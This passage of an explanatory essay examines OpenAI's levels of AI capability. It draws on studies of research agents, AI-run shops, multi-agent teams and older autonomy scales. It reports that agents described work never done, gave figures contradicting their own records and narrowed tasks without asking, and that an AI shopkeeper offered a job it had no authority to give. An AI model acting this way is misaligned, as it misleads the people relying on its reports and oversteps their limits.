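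AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, needs even less agency. A language model proposes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and an evolutionary search builds on the better ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list it among systems for automatically verifiable tasks, with reported improvements in mathematics and computing.

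A reliable verifier makes a low success rate tolerable. Suppose 3 attempts in 100 produce a real discovery, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the real ones but also 10% of the rest. The reviewer would accept about 2.7 real discoveries and 9.7 false ones, so only 22% of the accepted results would be real. The proof checker Lean accepts almost no false proofs, so nearly every proof that passes is sound. Without such a checker, an innovator has to either succeed far more often or judge its own work well before anyone can rely on it.

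### Open-ended research

Most research has no such checker. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on two machine learning questions for which a good answer was a matter of judgement. Both came from other researchers' unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading conference, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data that a model receives no longer resemble the data it expects.

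Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credits for experiments. It could search the web, rent processors and delegate tasks. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents had done all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. This surprised the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, since 9 of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

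The agents also began well, with first hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the persona agent, which had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods, settled on the first after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours on the basis of small experiments and never looked for a seventh, although it had more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

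Criticism didn't help the agents much. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could serve as a verifier in training, but they can't tell whether theirs was reliable. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

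They identify five causes of failure: poor judgement about what is worth publishing, uncreative responses to setbacks, an inability to abandon a failing approach, poor use of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. The first two are closer to what separates a scientist from a competent assistant, while the last three would hinder any long task. So the agents fell short of the strong reading partly because they were still poor agents, and some of the gap to level 4 may close as agents improve.

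This study shows that considerable agency isn't enough for good research, but it can't show whether invention requires agency, because every system in it was an agent. On the weak reading, the agents arguably passed, since each produced minor findings that interested the original authors.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had spent months answering the same question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same way. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one.

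A larger study from October 2026 used newer models and gave them more help. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from United States national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 projects covered quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials and related fields, and required only computation. The scientists also wrote down what a successful paper would have to establish, and the agents received these conditions at the start, so people had already chosen the question and defined success.

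Nine agents each wrote a paper on every project, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. The most common problem was integrity, where 114 papers failed, often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

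The main result uses a harsh standard, because a paper fails if it misses any item on a long list. The grader was also GPT-6 Astra, one of the models being tested, which may have favoured its own papers. Even so, Lee and colleagues saw some of the same weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues had found. The agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom reversed bad decisions, and narrowed the task without asking.

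The studies differ on honesty. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the final papers, although subagents had invented or distorted results five times during the work. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five. Those instructions and the later study's stricter definition of integrity may each explain part of the difference.

### Who chooses the question

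In mathematics and in both of these studies, people supplied the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own research, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

OpenAI's research intern also works on other people's questions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A task is well defined only once somebody has decided what to find out. OpenAI's claim to have built an intern is therefore not a claim to have reached level 4 as the strong reading defines it.

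OpenAI also classified what its researchers' agents write, using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. That share probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities is stronger evidence than this measure.

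People also still had to step in during many of the successful tasks, even though by mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour in the research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

One small study, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), did let the agent choose the question. Fujimura gave a coding agent a broad area, described in a sentence or two, and a procedure for finding a topic. The agent had to write at least twelve candidate questions and discard any whose answer followed from definitions or that it couldn't check against public data. It then sent the best five to another model for criticism and chose one. In five runs it wrote 77 candidates in nine fields, and each run ended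 in a finished paper without research advice from a person.

The sentence that set the area seems to have strongly influenced what the agent chose to study. In one earlier trial, the instructions gave no area, and the agent picked a textbook-style probability problem and stopped after about 12 minutes of its three hours. When the instructions named computer science, nearly half the candidates in one run concerned storage, compression and similar matters, apparently because the agent was working under limits on those things. Then Fujimura removed the field and suggested using open data on problems in society. Fourteen of the next 15 candidates were about society, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of industrial chemicals in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed between runs, so comparing the runs doesn't isolate the effect of that sentence.

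AI reviewers rated the five final papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is usually lower than the main conference's. No human expert graded them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers were more lenient than the human experts, and one recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected outright. It is therefore uncertain whether specialists in those fields would have thought the five questions worth asking.

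## From innovators to organizations

OpenAI describes level 5 as AI that can do the work of an organization. That could mean a single system that does everything a firm does, or many agents that divide the work as employees do. In the Y Combinator interview, Altman described it as an innovator's work at the scale of a whole company. By that description, an organization is a larger innovator, so level 4 comes before level 5 by definition.

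Most organizations don't depend on invention. Manheim argued that organizations can run without anyone who has a doctorate, and gave grocery stores, taxi companies and manufacturing plants as examples. A grocery store has to keep its shelves full, pay its staff and charge more for its goods than it paid, and it can do this for decades without inventing anything. If running a grocery store counts as the work of an organization, a system could reach level 5 without reaching level 4.

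Tan replied to Altman that several agents working together and correcting themselves already sounded to him like a very small organization. On this view, level 5 extends level 3 and, again, does not require invention. They also discussed companies that might earn billions of dollars a year with fewer than 100 employees, or even one. A one-person company would still fall short of level 5 if that person made the important decisions.

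### What individual skill leaves out

A test of a single agent's skill measures almost none of what running an organization requires. Suppose a grocery store replaces its staff with twenty copies of a capable agent. The copies have to divide the work, or two of them will order the same milk. An agent that delegates a job has to give another agent enough instructions and authority to finish it. They need a shared memory so that the agent on duty on Tuesday knows what another promised a supplier on Monday. Some have to check the others' work, and someone has to set each department's budget. If the store sells spoiled food, a person or a company has to be legally responsible.

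Communication is the easiest of these costs to calculate. If everyone in a group of n members talks to everyone else, the number of channels between them is

n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

Ten members have 45 channels and 100 members have 4,950, so a group ten times as large has 110 times as many channels. If each channel takes up 15 minutes of both members' time every week, each member spends 2¼ hours a week on communication in the small group and almost 25 hours in the large one.

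A hierarchy needs far fewer channels. If everyone except the head reports to exactly one person, 100 members have only 99 reporting lines. But information has to travel further. Suppose the head has ten managers, who split the other 89 members evenly. A message between workers in different teams goes from the sender to their manager, then to the head, the other manager and the recipient. If each of the four steps loses a tenth of the relevant detail that reaches it, about 66% arrives. The head also becomes a bottleneck, because 4,410 of the 4,950 pairs of members can reach each other only through the head. And if a manager stops working, the whole team loses its connection to the rest of the organization.

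AI agents run into similar overhead. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between 1 and 32 agents build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. They kept the model and instructions the same and counted the word fragments, or tokens, that the agents used. For most of the applications, the number of tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, which means that total token use was then growing faster than the number of agents. Token counts don't show whether the larger teams built better software.

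Wu and colleagues then tried a design in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and collects the results, with little direct contact between the specialists. They took the idea from Fred Brooks, whose work on software projects showed that adding people can make a team less productive. The new design roughly matched existing ones in quality and tokens used but took longer, as one would expect when most messages have to pass through one agent.

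*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares growing systems of agents with growing firms, whose cost per unit of output can fall or rise. It recommends judging an extra agent by what it adds and what it costs. By that standard, a larger organization of agents isn't necessarily more capable.

### Workers that can be copied

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that these costs would change greatly in a firm whose workers and managers were all AI. He thinks the main differences would come from copying and merging. A firm could train one outstanding engineer and run thousands of copies, spreading the cost of training across them. It could also copy a whole team that works well together.

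Managers could be copied too. Patel imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, whose copies replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer. He thinks the firm would no longer have to worry about employees who put their own interests first, because the copies would have the same goals.

The head of a large firm relies on summaries and filtered reports, which lose detail as they move up the hierarchy. With merging, a central AI could learn from everything its copies had seen. The copies could also exchange their internal representations directly instead of translating them into words, which Patel thinks would almost eliminate miscommunication.

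If this cut the time for each channel from 15 minutes to a minute and a half, each member of a group of 100 would spend about 2½ hours a week talking to all the others, close to what a member of a group of ten spent before. But in a group of 1,000, each member would again spend 25 hours. Faster communication raises the size at which a group becomes unmanageable, but doesn't remove the limit. Merging might do more, since copies that already know the same things have less to tell each other.

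Patel expects automated firms to grow much larger than today's. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because some work is cheaper to organize internally than to buy on the market. If internal costs fall, firms do more of the work themselves. Patel doesn't think one firm would necessarily take over the economy, because a firm needs profits and losses to find out whether its plans are good. He also expects a new problem of responsibility, since the AI running the firm would know everything about it and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

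Patel is 25% confident that automated firms will work roughly this way. He also assumes workers that can do basically anything a person can, including invent, so he doesn't address whether less capable workers could run a firm. That question must be answered to decide whether level 4 is a prerequisite.

Copying also reproduces a worker's blind spots. If a worker makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks, and a checker with different weaknesses misses one in ten of those mistakes, errors remain in 1% of tasks. If the checker is a copy of the worker and misses eight in ten, errors remain in 8%.

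### Businesses run by AI

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests agents by having them run real businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson wants to automate every part of an organization and uses each failure to gauge how far away that is, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The company signed a three-year lease on a shop at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to run the shop and manage its human staff.

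Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the store's interior design and stock and hired two people, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). The founders signed the lease and sometimes had to help with permits. Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, though it persuaded one employee to come in at the last minute. It also failed to tell applicants at the start of their interviews that their only boss would be an AI.

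The memory problems continued. In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). To avoid these mistakes, the store needed a calendar, a record of its rules and a manager that reliably consulted both, rather than a new idea.

Its poor sales are harder to explain. When the blog post *When an AI agent opens a new store* appeared, the store had taken in only $2,000, just over a quarter of one month's rent. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, said Luna could do each of the tasks of running a shop but might lack some "strategic element" needed to make a profit. Choosing goods that people in a neighbourhood want is a little like choosing a good research question, so the poor sales are the best evidence from the store that Luna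 lacked something besides reliability. But ordinary shopkeepers choose such goods without inventing anything, often by stocking what already sells elsewhere.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) linked to an SFGate reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. One unprofitable shop is weak evidence about AI managers, since many shops run by people also fail, and the founders hadn't expected this one to make much money.

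Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), trade was good after two weeks, although curiosity may have brought in many of the first customers. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers. So an agent can carry out a whole hiring process, a substantial part of an organization's work.

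The agent does much of a manager's work, but Andon Labs, a company run by people, remains responsible for it. The company legally employs the San Francisco staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when necessary, although Petersson describes the arrangement as having no human "decision-makers".

### A shop with an AI chief executive

Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop alone for about a month in 2025. The agent, called Claudius, lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

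Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including customer records and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also got two AI agents as colleagues. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, while Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

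Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staffing during the same period, so the profits don't show how much the division of work helped. Anthropic thinks procedures had one of the largest effects. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery times as soon as a request came in, but now it had to research both first. Anthropic concluded that bureaucracy matters because it gives workers a kind of institutional memory. Clothius also did well, which Anthropic thinks was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

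The chief executive was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, turning down more than a hundred. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses because both ran on the same underlying model. Patel's copied managers might have the same problem.

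Both agents had plenty of new ideas. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash welcomed it as innovative and began to work out the terms. Another employee had to tell the agents that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. Better checking would have prevented both mistakes.

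Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful caused many of the problems, because the models made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. People still had to deliver goods, stock the shelves and get the agents out of trouble. The failures came from poor judgement and weak controls, and the ability to make discoveries would not have fixed them.

### When a team does worse than one agent

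Real businesses are hard to compare because so much changes at once. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In the other three, they answered to a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total computation. The test covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

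The best result came from a team with a coordinator, which outperformed a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis. The worst came from agents working separately, which did 70% worse than a single agent on planning. These changes are relative, so if a single agent succeeded at 40% of tasks, the gain would raise that to about 72% and the loss would lower it to 12%.

The difference comes largely from the structure of the tasks. Several agents can examine different parts of a company's finances at the same time and combine their findings. In planning, each step depends on the ones before, and every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A single agent can see the whole history, whereas team members have to compress what they know into messages. They also share a fixed budget, so the more they use for coordination, the less they have for the task.

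Mistakes in the agents' work multiplied 17.2-fold when the agents worked separately, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator could catch them before combining the results. The failures that Kim and colleagues measured therefore came mainly from poor coordination and error control.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This favours the reading of level 5 as one system, since better models would gain less from working in teams. But Kim and colleagues held total computation constant, which is like dividing one person's working day among several employees. Firms usually hire people to get more work done, and the study did not test what a hundred agents could do with a hundred times the computation.

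The formula for predicting a team's results from its design and task explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. It is better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one in 87% of the cases set aside for testing.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench 2, another test by Andon Labs, has a single agent run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees, while some suppliers try to cheat it and some deliveries never arrive. The score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000. Epoch AI's undated *Vending-Bench 2* reports that even the top models earned only a small fraction of that. The final balance doesn't show whether an agent lost money through lapses or through an unambitious strategy.

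The first version of Vending-Bench shows the causes more clearly. Steel.dev, a site that catalogues agent benchmarks, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. Each task was simple, the agents had unlimited external memory, and the breakdowns had no clear relation to how full their context was, so the problem seems to have been how they retrieved and used information. Bloomberg's demanding wording of level 3 already requires the long-term reliability that these agents lacked.

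TheAgentCompany, an earlier benchmark by Xu and colleagues, tests agents on the work of employees in a simulated software company. Kim and colleagues cite a rate of 30% for tasks completed autonomously. The tasks are ordinary office and programming work, so a lack of inventiveness can't explain most of the failures. The benchmark tests how well an agent does individual jobs more than whether a group of agents could run the company.

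The experiments support placing organizations after agents, since the businesses suffered most from forgetfulness and poor checking. They provide no evidence that invention is a prerequisite, but none of the businesses depended on invention. Running a vending machine can't show whether an AI could run a drug company without being able to discover drugs.

### Where AGI falls on the ladder

Goldman asked whether AGI would be level 5, level 4 if an AI helped to invent a cure for cancer, or an unannounced level 6. She also asked where to place artificial superintelligence, a term OpenAI had used for AI more intelligent than all humans combined.

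OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and this definition doesn't correspond neatly to any level. A system that could run a grocery store would do the work of an organization but might be worse than people at most other jobs. Another system might be better than individual workers at most jobs, yet a hundred copies of it might fail to run a firm together.

Level 5 could mean doing the work of any organization or of just one. If it means any organization, that includes hospitals, carmakers and research laboratories, and a system that could do all their work would easily meet OpenAI's definition of AGI. That would explain why the ladder ends there, and it would make level 4 a prerequisite, because some organizations exist to invent things. If running one modest business is enough, level 5 requires neither invention nor AGI, and there is much less reason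 to put it at the top.

The narrator of the DevDay video *OpenAI* thought the ladder set a very high bar for AGI, since neither human-level reasoning nor the ability to act would be enough. He said many people would think AGI had arrived well before a system could do the work of an organization. He also wondered whether OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI to set the bar so high.

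At the same event, Altman described a more specific milestone, a system "materially better" than all of OpenAI at AI research. He compared it with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. People had long treated that test as a clear milestone, he said, but AI went past it and nobody cared. He thought progress would probably still follow a smooth exponential curve when a system reached the new milestone.

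The milestone combines levels 4 and 5, because the system would have to make discoveries and match the work of a whole company. It is easier to test than level 5 because it specifies the organization and the kind of work. It could also matter far more than an automated shop, since a system that does AI research better than its makers could help build its own successors.

The narrator pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework at the time treated fully autonomous AI research as a critical risk, because it might set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. OpenAI had said it would not train models that posed a critical risk, so Altman seemed to be describing a system his company had promised not to build.

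## Earlier roadmaps with a similar order

By 1978 engineers were numbering the steps between a machine that helps a person and one that works alone. Several AI roadmaps from before July 2024 also go from knowledge to independent action, roughly as OpenAI's ladder does. The reasons for the order differ between roadmaps, and some of those reasons don't support OpenAI's order.

### Scales of automation

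The oldest of these scales came from work on undersea robots. In the 1970s nobody could build one reliable enough to do varied jobs on the seabed by itself, so engineers looked for ways to let a computer take over part of a human operator's work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of sharing control between the two. Later writers usually shorten its three-page table, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) did in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

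| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Offers every available option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to tell the person |
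| 10 | Makes every decision and acts without regard to the person |

The levels describe a designer's options and rise with the amount of control the person hands over. A higher level doesn't require a more capable computer. To move a system from level 5 to level 6, a programmer may only have to replace an approval button with a countdown.

A thermostat turns on the boiler without needing approval or notifying anyone, which puts it near the top of the scale. A program that recommends a treatment for a rare disease and leaves the decision to a doctor is at level 4, although it needs far more knowledge. The scale therefore can't support the claim that a machine must reason well before it can act. Its only overlaps with OpenAI's ladder are the agent step and a loose likeness between a computer that offers advice and a chatbot.

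Parasuraman and colleagues also divided each job into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Analysis comes before action, much as reasoners come before agents in OpenAI's ladder, but this is the order of work within a single job, not the order in which engineers learn to automate the functions. Cruise control, for example, automates an action that requires hardly any analysis.

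Various industries have since defined levels of automation to suit their own equipment, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020). The best known are the driving levels that the engineering standards body SAE International introduced in 2014. At level 0 the driver does all the driving. At level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at level 2 it helps with both while the driver watches the road. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver has to take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs no backup driver within its limits, such as one city in good weather. A level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could.

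SAE noted in its summary of the standard that the levels implied no particular order of arrival on the market. A company can develop a driverless taxi for one city (level 4) without selling a car that hands control back to its driver (level 3). The levels are useful even if no company develops them in sequence, because a buyer can use them to see what the driver still has to do.

Bloomberg's story, as carried by TechCentral, compared a 2023 Google DeepMind scale with these driving levels, and Axios compared OpenAI's ladder with them. OpenAI's ladder most resembles the driving levels at level 3, especially in Bloomberg's more demanding wording. The resemblance ends there, because a level 5 car does the same job as a level 2 car with less supervision, whereas OpenAI's innovators and organizations do different jobs from its agents.

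### From text to the social world

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) orders language-learning systems by how much of the world they can learn from, and calls each stage a World Scope.

| World Scope | What the system can learn from | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A limited collection of text, often with notes on its grammar | The variety of written language |
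| 2. Internet | Eventually, everything people have ever written | What people leave out because everyone can see or hear it |
| 3. Perception | Sights, sounds and touch | The results of its own actions |
| 4. Embodiment | Its actions in a real or simulated world | The intentions of other people |
| 5. Social | Taking part in activities with people | |

They illustrated the first four scopes by asking whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system at scope 1 may have learned only that all three can be held. At scope 2, it may have learned from text that oranges and baseballs roll. At scope 3, which adds perception, it may see how easily each one squashes, but it could misjudge the force involved because people treat baseballs so roughly. At scope 4, a system that has handled all three has learned that an orange feels like a baseball in the hand but, like a banana, has a peel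 and can be eaten.

The step to scope 5 concerns why people use words. Someone who sees "BULL" painted on a fence around a field infers that there is a dangerous animal on the other side. The word alone doesn't convey that, so the reader has to work out why someone painted it there.

Bisk and colleagues wrote the upper scopes as a nested series:

WS2 ⊂ WS3 ⊂ WS4 ⊂ WS5

The symbol means "is contained in", so each scope includes the information sources of the scopes below it. They also proposed tests for whether a system has reached a scope. A system isn't at scope 3 if it can succeed at its task without perceiving anything. It isn't at scope 4 if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, which excludes a chess program. To be at scope 5, it must need a person's cooperation to reach its goals.

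This claim is more definite than Altman's "best guess" about OpenAI's order, but it concerns sources of information, and abilities need not arrive in the same order even when the sources are nested. A robot can learn to grasp objects without having read anything, and other roadmaps begin with bodies and senses.

Part of the case for going beyond text was that the gains from larger language models seemed to be shrinking. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%, within a few percentage points of each other. GPT-3, with 175 billion, gained another 8 points but still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Bisk and colleagues concluded that models would need perception and other kinds of experience to learn the remaining aspects of meaning.

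Training on text has since improved models much more than that trend suggested, at least in reasoning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, built on a base model trained only on text, learned to solve most of the problems in a difficult mathematics contest, so a reasoner doesn't need perception. This result does little to weaken the original claim, because performance in a mathematics contest is little evidence of whether a system understands words for physical things.

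The step from perception to action has better support. McGrew said that computer-using agents had to wait until models could handle images, and Bisk and colleagues' order includes the same dependency.

The two orders differ most in where they place conversation, which is OpenAI's lowest level but part of the social world at the top of Bisk and colleagues' scale. Bisk and colleagues did not count the chatbots of 2020 as social, because the chatbots often didn't learn from individual experiences and had no lasting environment in which to observe the effects of what they wrote. Their highest scope also requires a system to depend on people, while OpenAI's highest level describes a system that could replace a whole organization of people.

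### Performance and autonomy on separate scales

Google DeepMind's scale appeared in November 2023 in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It grades a system by how well it performs compared with people who have the relevant skill, and by whether it is narrow or general.

| Performance level | Standard | Example of a narrow system | General system in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
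| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar models |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

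There is also a level 0 for tools that don't use AI, such as calculators. The performance levels are cumulative by definition, so Morris and colleagues didn't have to show that one activity depends on another.

"Levels of AGI" requires a general system to meet a level's standard on most non-physical tasks, but doesn't fix how many. It suggests the share would be very high, though probably not 100%. Suppose a system reaches the 90th percentile on six tasks out of ten and the 50th on three more, but fails the last. It is Expert if a simple majority is enough and Competent if the rule is nine out of ten.

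Morris and colleagues argued that a system can't be general without abilities such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, but that it doesn't need a body. They didn't specify the order in which a system acquires particular skills, but they warned that this order could affect safety. For example, a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be dangerous.

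Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale and estimated which kinds of system would probably make each level work in practice.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Systems likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
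| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads and the person guides it or does subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Morris and colleagues wrote that better capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". Designers and users can still keep a system as a consultant when it is good enough to act alone. A hospital might do so for safety, and a teacher might want students to work without AI at all. Morris and colleagues modelled their approach on the SAE levels but departed from Sheridan's scales, which they thought described automation too much from the computer's side.

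This scale puts full autonomy at the top, after nearly every other ability, while OpenAI puts agents in the middle, before innovators. Morris and colleagues gave protein folding as an example of AI at autonomy level 4, when fully autonomous assistants did not yet exist. If AI that aids in invention counts as an innovator, AlphaFold reached OpenAI's level 4 before there were useful general agents. But AlphaFold can't converse or operate a computer, so it is weak evidence about the order in which a general system would gain these abilities.

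*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the Google DeepMind scale because it treats generality as a choice between narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. On their scale, a system could become more general without getting better at anything it already does. Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls the 2023 levels a first step and says that measures of progress still lack a firm basis in evidence.

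*Levels of AGI* influenced at least one other roadmap before OpenAI's meeting. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) used the earlier paper's six principles for defining AGI to draw up three levels. The lowest, Embryonic AGI, matches or beats people on particular benchmarks, as the best systems of the time did. A system at the middle level can replace people in many tasks, but people still have to build it. The highest, Ultimate AGI, develops itself without human help. As the levels rise, people are needed less, first to do the work and then to build the system that does it. The top level partly resembles OpenAI's innovator level, but it requires a system to invent only its own improvements.

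### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) took the separation of ability from autonomy further. It defined autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Its five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

To show that this is a choice, they imagined an agent that has the same model, tools and abilities in every case and always gets the same request, to investigate the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. A user acting as an operator plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or completes lines of code. A user acting as a collaborator divides the plan with the agent and can take over its work at any time. A user acting as a consultant reviews a plan that the agent has drawn up, then answers questions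 while the agent works for long periods.

A weak system can also be highly autonomous. Feng and colleagues described an agent that has only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, doing large numbers of calculations without supervision. Another agent might have many more tools but be less autonomous because it asks its user for feedback before acting.

Their argument is a problem for OpenAI's level 3, because "taking actions for a user for several days" requires both ability and permission. An agent that stops every ten minutes to ask for approval may be unable to continue alone, or its developers may not want it to. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator at only the second of their five levels, where the user is a collaborator. Operator's release therefore shows that OpenAI had a product that could act on websites, but not how long the model could work unsupervised.

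Feng and colleagues acknowledged that autonomy isn't entirely independent of capability. A developer can let a poor agent run unattended for a week, but that won't make its work useful. Morris and colleagues take a similar view, and their table estimates when an arrangement could succeed. Both papers suggest separating two questions that OpenAI's level 3 combines: how much an agent can do reliably, and how much people allow it to do.

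### From chatbot to co-worker to researcher

The roadmap closest to OpenAI's in date and order is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) dates its publication to 4 June 2024, five weeks before OpenAI's staff meeting. Aschenbrenner expected chatbots to become agents that work like remote colleagues, and those agents to be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027.

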